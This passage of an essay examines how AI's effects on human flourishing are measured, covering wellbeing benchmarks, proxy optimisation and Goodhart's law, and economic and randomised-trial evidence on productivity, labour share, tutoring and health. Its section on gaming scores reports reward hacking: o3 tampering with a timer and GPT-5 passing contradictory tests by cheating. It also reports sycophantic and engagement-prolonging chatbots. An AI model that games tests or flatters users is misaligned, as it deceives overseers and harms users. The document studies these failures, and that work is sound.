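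This test mostly measures how easily a business that builds a product on a model could turn the model against its users. Three AI models judged the replies after people had scored some by hand, according to *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing*. Two of the judges, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also among the four models that resisted being turned against users. That may be a coincidence, but researchers disagree about how much AI judges favour their own family of models.

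ImpactBench grew out of a two-day workshop at the MIT Media Lab in October 2025. Eighty experts from over 40 institutions drew up 26 categories of risk and 24 of opportunity, according to MIT Media Lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI*. The lab and its partners released the benchmark a year later, with support from Google's philanthropic arm. According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, the team listed 809 behaviours, 460 good and 349 bad, and wrote six scenarios for each, half with a teenage user and half with an adult. An AI model plays the user and pursues a hidden aim over several turns. Another AI model then decides whether the behaviour occurred. Testing ten models takes 809 × 6 × 10 = 48,540 conversations.

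The models showed the good behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided the bad ones 53.1% of the time. They did worst on learning, where they avoided the bad behaviours in only 16.3% of cases. In one conversation, a model first asked for a student's own ideas, but then wrote the whole essay. In emotional conversations, models avoided trying to prolong the conversation only 1.7% of the time. Outside experts agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, though they barely agreed with each other on some behaviours.

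The benchmarks can also reward conflicting behavior. The Flourishing AI Benchmark gives a reply that defers or doesn't answer the lowest score, the same as a harmful one. ImpactBench lowers a model's score for offering a diagnosis without a clinician's oversight. Training a model to be more forthcoming about health could therefore raise its score on the first benchmark and lower it on the second.

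None of these benchmarks measures human outcomes, because the user is either simulated or absent. MIT Media Lab writes that its scores do not directly measure effects on users. Erika Anderson, who founded Building Humane Technology, conceded the same about benchmarks after the workshop, in *The measurement problem we can't ignore*.

Researchers could test whether a model's scores reflect its effect on people's lives by randomly assigning people to high-scoring and low-scoring models and comparing their lives some months later. MIT Media Lab calls linking the scores to real outcomes an essential next step. *State of AI & Human Flourishing* describes the lab's pilot survey of 1,000 people, which relates their use of AI to validated measures of flourishing. People who choose an AI companion probably differed from others beforehand, so differences in their flourishing may not be due to AI.

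### Return on flourishing

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, want to measure changes in people's lives. Two of them work with VanderWeele's programme at Harvard and the third at WTW, a consulting firm. Their August paper has six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They combine surveys with data that organisations already collect, such as sickness absence, because surveys are too slow and costly for companies that are adopting AI quickly. Total flourishing, *F*, is a weighted sum of the six, and the return on flourishing is

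RoF = Δ*F* / *C*

where Δ*F* is the change in flourishing and *C* is the resources spent. The change should be relative to what would have happened without the AI system, so a company would introduce it in some units first and use the others for comparison.

To pass, a system must have a positive return and do at least as well as the alternatives. No dimension may fall below an agreed minimum, no group of people may suffer an unacceptable loss, and the result must hold up under other reasonable weights. Ruan and colleagues imagine a firm in which AI raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, while workers lose autonomy, security and meaning. An ordinary business case would justify the system, but under their rules the firm would have to redesign it.

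The firm is hypothetical, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has calibrated the weights or tried the method. A ratio can also favor a cheap project over one that does more good. A project that raises *F* by 2 points for $1 million has a lower return than one that raises it by half a point for $100,000, though the first does four times as much good. Some of the quick indicators are easy to manipulate. For example, an employer could cut sickness absence by punishing people who stay home ill.

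A bigger problem is that Ruan and colleagues also propose training AI on the measure. The system would maximise

*R* = α*Π* + β*F*

where *Π* is profit or output, and β grows as society gets richer. Elsewhere they write that the return on flourishing is not a ready-made reward function and should not override people's rights. But *R* contains only the weighted sum. None of the minimums appears in it, so a system trained this way could trade relationships for income whenever the weights made that worthwhile.

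Companies have begun to report on similar goals. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists prosperity and human flourishing as one of five pillars. According to its foreword, the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its Ebola situation report in under an hour instead of up to a day. In Ruan and colleagues' terms, this is a reduction in *C*, while any resulting drop in Ebola cases would count toward Δ*F*.

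### Why a target is easier to game than a monitor

Goodhart's law applies especially to AI, because training is a search for whatever raises a score. Suppose each candidate model's score is its true benefit to users plus an error, and the two vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a regulator scores one model picked at random, the error averages zero. If a company builds 1,000 candidates and releases the one with the highest score, that model will score about 46 points above average, but only about 23 of those points will be real benefit. Even if nobody cheats, choosing the highest score selects for error as much as for benefit.

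Something like this has happened on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4.

Models can also learn to cheat on the tests used to measure them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at one set of research tasks, for instance by tampering with the timer that measured its program's speed. On a broader set of tasks it cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts. It probably cheated more on the first set because it could see the full scoring program. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version. Hiding the tests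 cut the cheating to almost nothing. Developers have since replaced both models, and the rates may be different now.

A test is harder to keep secret when the measure is meant to be public. HumaneBench is open source, and anyone can read ImpactBench's scenarios and transcripts. Outsiders can therefore check the results, but a developer can also train a model on the tests. If a developer did so, a high score would be weak evidence of how the model treats real users.

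### What happens to whatever the score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved what happens when a powerful optimiser pursues a score, or proxy, that covers only some of the things people value. In their model, all of these things draw on the same limited resources.

Suppose a person has 30 hours a week to divide between earning income (*I*), looking after their health (*H*) and free time (*T*). Each extra hour adds less than the one before:

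welfare = √*I* + √*H* + √*T*

An AI system that plans the person's week has to maximise √*I* + √*H*, because nobody measured free time.

| Hours for income | Hours for health | Free time | Proxy | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 18 | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| 13 | 13 | 4 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

At first the proxy and welfare rise together, because the person starts with more free time than is best for them. Then welfare falls while the proxy keeps rising. Free time ends at zero, because as long as any is left, the system can raise the proxy by converting that time into income or health. This argument proves the first theorem, which is that if the optimiser settles anywhere, everything the proxy leaves out is at its minimum.

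The loss can be small, and in the example welfare falls by only 15%. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, increasing or decreasing any one good far enough must either be impossible or make people worse off overall, as happens when each extra unit matters less than the last. Second, the omitted good must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system that should promote advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diverse content and the community's well-being. Whichever two of the four the designers optimise, users eventually end up worse off than at the start.

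The model holds total resources fixed, which is a strange assumption for AI. If the system also doubled what each week could produce, as though the week had 60 hours, the person would end up with 30, 30 and 0. Their welfare would rise from 9.1 to 11.0, which would look like success compared with the past, but an even split would give 13.4.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to forbid the system to change anything the proxy omits. In the example, free time would stay at 18 hours and nothing would improve, because the other 12 hours are already evenly split. It is also hard to forbid changes to things nobody has listed. The second is to update the proxy. People regularly review the state of the world, choose the goods that matter most at that point, and give the system a new objective or switch it off. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the system doesn't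 waste resources and changes things slowly compared with how often people review them. In their model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome.

Updating the proxy works only if the people doing it notice what it leaves out. In the model they can see everything. In the example, a government that looked only at income and health would find both at record levels and have no reason to change the proxy.

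Getting the weights slightly wrong can be as damaging as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines proxies that give some reward for a step towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but takes 100 days each time, an average of one point a day. If staying at an intermediate step earns 5 points a day, the highest-scoring policy is to stay there forever. VanderWeele includes financial security mainly as a means to the other domains, so any index that adds its score to theirs risks this error.

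### When users approve but don't benefit

AI companies already optimise one proxy for welfare, whether users like the reply. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had become excessively flattering. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal keeping flattery in check. Tests with users had looked good, and the company released the update even though some expert testers felt the model was slightly off.

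Experiments show that users can prefer a chatbot that does harm. Before their study appeared in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom talked to a flattering chatbot about a personal conflict. Those people became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again, so a company that asked users to choose between a flattering chatbot and a non-flattering one would have picked the one that did harm.

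Ruan and colleagues describe a longer trial by Ibrahim and others (2026), which assigned people for three weeks to chatbots that differed in how much they flattered users. People given the more flattering chatbots became less satisfied with talking to others in person and were more likely to return to the chatbot. Similarly, people in the French trial enjoyed their conversations with AI and grew lonelier.

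*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) scores single replies against a code that bans, among other things, hooks that keep users talking longer than they wanted. The most capable models did not always follow the code best, and giving models longer to reason did not reduce violations, so more capable models may not solve the problem.

### Rising numbers and falling influence

Paul Christiano generalised the problem in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. An AI system can learn to persuade someone by trial and error because it soon finds out whether it has succeeded, but it has no such quick test of whether it has helped that person work out what is true. Christiano draws the same contrast between improving people's reported life satisfaction and helping them live good lives. He expects AI to get much better at whatever is easy to measure, so the easy measures work well as proxies at first but later stop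 matching what people wanted. Companies' profits might come to depend on manipulating customers, and police might cut reported crime by suppressing complaints. There may be no single moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that research on people who act for others, such as managers, does not show that employers lose more when these agents are cleverer. The objection is reasonable, but courts, rivals and reputations limit what human agents can get away with, and the evidence doesn't show whether these limits would restrain AI as well. A second reply is that AI makes hard things easier to measure. ImpactBench used an AI judge to read 48,540 conversations, which would have taken people years. The gain is limited because experts disagree about some of the behaviours ImpactBench measures.

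*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes a decline that could happen without any AI system deceiving anyone. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, economies and governments will depend less on people and face less pressure to look after them. Economic indicators could stay healthy. Suppose output rises from 100 to 400 while household spending rises from 60 to 90. Everyone could be 50% better off, but households' share of the economy would have fallen from 60% to 22.5%, and businesses would have much less reason to care what households want.

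Critics answer that people could keep their influence by owning the machines, through shares, pensions or taxes, and that AI systems that served their users faithfully could warn them and help them organise. Both could work, but ownership depends on laws that people would have to defend after governments had stopped needing their labour or taxes. The disagreement is mainly about whether people would act while they still had the power to, which current data can't settle.

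In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) blame an economy that pursues endless growth, and propose aiming for enough of each good instead of as much as possible of one. In the earlier example, a minimum of ten hours of free time would have stopped the system at the best point, but only if someone had included free time among the goods.

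Households' share of spending, which national accounts already record, would be an early sign of the economic part of the decline in human influence that Kulveit describes. Political influence is harder to measure. The United Nations dashboard includes confidence in the civil service, but that confidence could rise even as people become less able to change what the civil service does.

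## What the measures show about AI so far

Kulveit and his co-authors fear that output could rise while people's share of it shrinks. In the United States, both have happened since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But workers' share of income began falling two decades earlier, and national statistics cannot show how much AI has added to the fall. Studies that compare people who have AI with similar people who don't can measure its effects, but so far they cover only particular jobs, classrooms and clinics.

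### The American economy since ChatGPT

Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). One quarter is a poor guide because estimates get revised and growth varies from quarter to quarter. A month earlier, the agency had estimated 3.4% for the same quarter. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth.

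Labour productivity (output per hour worked) is more informative over a full year. The table covers American businesses outside farming, which produce about three-quarters of GDP. The figures come from the November and December editions of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Change from a year earlier | Output per hour | Real hourly pay and benefits |
|---|---|---|
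| 2023 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% | 0.7% |

Between 2022 and 2025 output per hour rose by 7.7% and real hourly pay by 3.7%, so workers got less than a proportional share of the gain. Part of the gap arises because the BLS adjusts pay for consumer prices but output for the prices of what businesses produce. Crafts found the same mismatch in Allen's figures for Britain. In 2025 consumer prices rose a little faster than output prices, so the gap slightly exaggerates the shift from workers to owners.

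The pay figure is also a mean, so very large salaries at a few AI companies raise it. Neither column includes what people gain from free chatbots.

### Three figures for labour's share

Reports published in 2026 have put labour's share of American income at 54.1%, 52.8% and 49.6%. The figures differ partly because they refer to different dates and partly because they measure different things.

*Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (Scheid, 2026) put the labor share at 54.1% on 30 June, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics had published a first-quarter figure of 53.7% on 4 June. Scheid probably used the preliminary figure. In its June release, the BLS lowered its estimate of output growth, as well as its estimates of hourly pay growth for that quarter and the one before. Reversing those revisions gives 54.1%.

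The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) put labour's share for the second quarter at 52.8% in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. In November it put the third quarter at 53.0% and called that the lowest level since the series began in 1947. For both statements to be correct, the second-quarter figure must have been revised to more than 53.0% in the meantime. In September the Bureau of Economic Analysis had revised its national accounts back to 2021, which also changed the BLS figures. Comparing the two press releases would therefore show a rise in labour's share, while the revised series shows a fall. The BLS has since lowered the third-quarter figure to 52.7%.

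The 49.6% is also for the third quarter, but it is employees' pay and benefits divided by gross domestic income, the total of all incomes earned in the country. The BLS leaves out government, non-profit organisations and the rent that statisticians count homeowners as paying themselves. It also counts part of self-employed people's earnings as pay, assuming that they make the same per hour as employees.

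Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that workers will probably get under half of US income in 2026, which has not happened in any other year since 1929. That is true if only employees count as workers, but including the self-employed would probably put the share back above half. For example, if employees earn 50, self-employed people earn 5 for their work, and owners of capital receive 45, labour's share is 50% counting only employees and 55% with the self-employed included.

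### Oil, imports and an older trend

The US labour share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, summarised in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives a share of 63.9% for the first quarter of 2000. By early 2025 it was 55.3%, so about three-quarters of the fall since 2000 had already happened.

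Since then the share has fallen faster, by about 2.6 points in eighteen months. The timing is consistent with AI being a cause, but oil also pushed up inflation in the spring and summer of 2026, and real hourly pay fell at an annual rate of 3.1% in the second quarter, according to the first estimate of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). Scheid also reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the fall since Covid was similar to the falls after earlier recessions. One of them told Scheid that the share appeared to be falling across all industries. If AI were the main cause, the fall would probably be much larger in software and finance than in restaurants.

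GDP is no better at isolating AI's effect, partly because of how statisticians treat imported computers. They add up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports. An American company that buys a $30,000 server from abroad adds $30,000 to both investment and imports, so GDP doesn't change. Net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023, according to Roytburg's *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (2026). The servers raise GDP later only if Americans use them to produce something people buy. Building a data centre raises GDP straight away, but that spending is a cost of AI and doesn't measure its benefits.

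### Whether productivity now shows AI

Economists disagree about whether any of the recent productivity growth comes from AI. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economics blogger aleximas first concluded that gains in individual tasks had not reached the national figures, but changed that view in March 2026, just after the BLS cut its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised estimated productivity. Jason Furman, a former economic adviser to President Obama, also came to share Brynjolfsson's view that AI was showing up in the data. Furman calculated that productivity was 2.2% higher than the Congressional Budget Office had forecast just before the pandemic.

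Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the gains largely predate the AI boom. He credits a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and cutbacks by firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic.

Whether recent American productivity growth is unusual depends on the baseline. Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947, so the faster growth may be something new or only a recovery from an unusually weak 2010s. The timing also gives Brynjolfsson little support, because growth was fastest in 2024 and slowed in 2025, when more people were using better AI. The BLS now puts 2025 growth at 2.3%, below the 2.7% he estimated.

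Companies' estimates suggest that AI's effect is still too small to see in overall productivity growth. Salomé Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 finance chiefs, whose answers implied that AI raised productivity in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and skilled services and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives expected roughly double that in 2026. A contribution of half a percentage point would be large for a single technology, but productivity growth changed by more than a point between 2023 and 2024 for reasons nobody has established.

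It would not be surprising if AI's benefits took time to appear in productivity statistics. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain such delays with the "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend time learning and reorganising before they produce more. For example, a firm's 100 workers might make 100 units a year. One year ten of them stop producing to redesign the work around AI, so output falls to 90. The next year all 100 are back and make 115. Productivity has really improved by 15%, but in the statistics it falls by 10% and then rises by 28%. If this is happening now, the figures understate AI's benefit, and in a few years they will overstate it.

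Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, think the accounts also miss AI because businesses buy much of it as an input. If a law firm spends $1,000 on AI and bills a client $10,000, GDP includes the $10,000 and the AI has no separate entry. They estimate that the computing behind American AI was worth $37 billion in 2023 and $219 billion in 2025, still only about 0.7% of GDP. They find that quality-adjusted AI output grew by over 2,000% a year.

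That last figure is weak evidence about welfare. It relies on a price index that falls by 94% a year because ever cheaper models reach the same benchmark scores. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that higher scores may not translate into economic value. Korinek works at the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which gains if people think official statistics understate AI.

### A smaller share of a larger income

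A falling labour share doesn't have to mean lower pay. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from the fact that the hourly wage *w* equals labour's share λ times output per hour:

*w* = λ × *Y*/*L*

If labour's share of output falls from 60% to 55% while output per hour rises by 20%, hourly pay rises by 10%. Automation that lowers labour's share raises pay only if output grows enough to offset the smaller share. Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. They estimate that labour's share is above that level in all twelve rich countries they studied, and that cutting it by 1% of its value in the United States (from 60% to 59.4%, for example) would raise the average wage there by 2.4%. They calculate that the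 falling share produced about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

They caution that an average can rise while many workers lose, and that ownership of capital is very unequal. If labor's share of income is falling because large companies face little competition and can charge more, the argument doesn't apply and wages would fall.

The size of their estimate also depends on a questionable assumption, that the level of technology *A* stays fixed while labour's share changes. In the simplest version of their model,

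*w* = λ × *A* × *k*^(1−λ)

where *k* is capital per hour of work. Suppose *k* is $200 and the share falls from 60% to 59%. The wage rises by 3.7%. If an economist measures the same capital in thousands of dollars, so that *k* is 0.2, the wage falls by 3.2%. Nothing about the economy has changed, but "fixed technology" means something different in each case. The American estimates are close to this simple version, so the 2.4% figure is not one to rely on. The general point survives, since American workers' real pay has grown since 2022 while their share has shrunk.

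### Comparisons that can isolate AI

One way to estimate what would have happened without AI is to compare occupations. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated how many of each occupation's tasks language models could help with, and economists call an occupation "exposed" if the number is high. About 19% of American workers have at least half their tasks exposed. The effect of AI is then the change in exposed occupations minus the change in the others:

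effect = (*E*₁ − *E*₀) − (*U*₁ − *U*₀)

where *E* is employment in exposed occupations, *U* is employment in unexposed ones, and 0 and 1 mean before and after. If *E* goes from 100 to 94 while *U* goes from 100 to 104, the estimate is −10. This is right only if the two groups would otherwise have moved together, and nobody can check that directly.

Comparisons based on staggered adoption work better when a company introduces a tool to some staff before others. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond used this method to study 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software firm. Agents who had the AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour than they would have without it, judging by agents who were still waiting for it. Less experienced agents improved by 30–35%, and the most skilled hardly improved at all.

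In a randomised trial, chance decides where AI is used, so the groups being compared should differ in nothing else. The testing organisation METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and chose at random which ones they could use AI on. AI made them 19% slower, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools date from early 2025 and much better ones have replaced them. The finding that workers can misjudge how much time AI saves them is still relevant, because many surveys rely on workers' own estimates.

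### Young workers and Danish payrolls

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. After ChatGPT's release, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 16% relative to trend, while employment of senior workers held steady, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*. Much of a relative fall can come from firms hiring fewer new people, so the figure does not mean that 16% of young workers lost their jobs.

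The decline could also reflect an ordinary slump in technology. Interest rates began rising in 2022, just after technology companies had finished a hiring spree, and programmers are among the workers most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors allowed for shocks to each firm and repeated the analysis without technology companies, and the decline remained. Bouke Klein Teeselink found something similar in Britain, where exposed firms cut mainly junior jobs, although interest rates rose there too.

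Other economists looked at the whole labour market and found little effect from AI. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale saw no clear relation between exposure to AI and unemployment up to August 2025. Jonathan Hartley and colleagues found small wage gains in exposed occupations and no significant fall in employment. These results are consistent with the payroll study. If the young workers affected are 2% of the workforce, a 16% fall in their employment removes about 0.3% of all jobs, which a national survey could easily miss. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that argues against new regulation of AI, takes the overall pattern as evidence of limited disruption. That is fair for the average worker, but less so for people leaving university.

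Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard have the strongest evidence of no effect. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT was released, they ruled out any effect on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't hire fewer young people either. Yet where employers provided chatbots and training, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day.

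Chatbot users were more likely to change occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who did, but they were too few to raise the average.

The Danish data end in 2024, before AI agents could do hours of work unattended. The design can also miss effects that spread between firms. If a firm with chatbots cuts its prices, its rivals may have to cut staff or pay as well, and comparing the two firms would then show no difference even though AI had affected both. The records also don't show who benefited from the hour saved. Employers or customers could have benefited, or workers could have taken longer breaks, but only longer breaks would make workers better off directly.

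### AI tutors

Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026, with very different results.

| Trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, June | Eight weeks of teacher-led sessions in Sierra Leone | Maths scores up 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, August | 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Small gains, similar to those without an AI tutor |
| Liu and colleagues, October | Courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university | Final grades down 0.37 standard deviations |

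A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves an average pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 moves one down to the 36th. Google DeepMind's report on a test of Google's own product, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, equates its 0.26 gain with over a year of typical progress. Typical progress there must therefore be less than 0.26 standard deviations a year, so the same gain would equal fewer years of progress in a country with better schools. The strongest pupils in the study gained most.

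*One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, reports on a Tennessee trial that added an AI tutor to Khan Academy, an online learning site. Students seldom used the tutor, so the trial shows more about the effect of offering a tutor than about the effect of using one. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, by Liu and colleagues, compared sections of the same university course. Grades were lower in the sections with the tutor, perhaps because students leaned on it instead of studying.

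Other experiments make that explanation plausible. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn a new coding library. Those with AI help finished only about two minutes sooner than the others, and scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67%. In Argentina, Guillermo Cruces and colleagues gave 1,174 adults a business problem. AI closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between people with more and less education, but most of the gap came back when they worked without it. A good score with AI help is therefore weak evidence that someone has learned anything.

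### From a trial to a country

Results like these can't simply be multiplied by the population, because they apply to only some workers and some of their tasks. The customer-support assistant raised output by 15%. If support agents were 2% of a country's workers, that would add about 0.3% to national output, and only if their employers had a use for the extra capacity. Similarly, if writing code takes 30% of a programmer's week and AI halves that time, the week's work shrinks by 15%, because meetings and code reviews take as long as before.

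How many pupils use a tutor matters just as much. If a fifth of pupils used one as the Sierra Leonean classes did and the rest ignored it, the average gain across all pupils would be about 0.05 standard deviations.

People in a trial also compete with people outside it. A tutored student may win a university place that another student would have had, in which case the country gains much less than the trial measures. A trial can also miss benefits, as when a trial of support agents leaves out the customers who get faster answers. The national effect could therefore be smaller or larger than the trial's, and the trials on loneliness have the same limitation. Measuring the national effect would require randomising whole towns or school districts, so that the competition happens inside the experiment.

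### Poorer countries and health

There is little evidence from poor countries. Apart from the tutoring in Sierra Leone, the most informative trial is one that Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran in 2023 with 640 small business owners in Kenya. They gave some owners an AI assistant through WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. After five months there was no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Owners who had been doing well did about 15% better, and those who had been doing badly did 8–10% worse. The assistant used GPT-4, which is now old, and a better model might give weaker businesses safer advice. There is still no good evidence on whether AI has changed the poverty rate or life expectancy of any poor country.

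The largest health trial took place in Sweden, a rich country. Jessie Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening supported by AI. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group. Women in the AI group were no more likely to get a false alarm.

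Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily save lives, because some tumours would never have caused harm. A better sign is the number of cancers that appear between screenings, which tend to be the dangerous ones that radiologists missed. The AI group had 82 of these and the other group had 93, but that difference could easily be chance. The clearest benefit so far is a lighter workload for radiologists. It will take years of follow-up to establish whether fewer women die, partly because most women with breast cancer in Sweden survive it for a long time.
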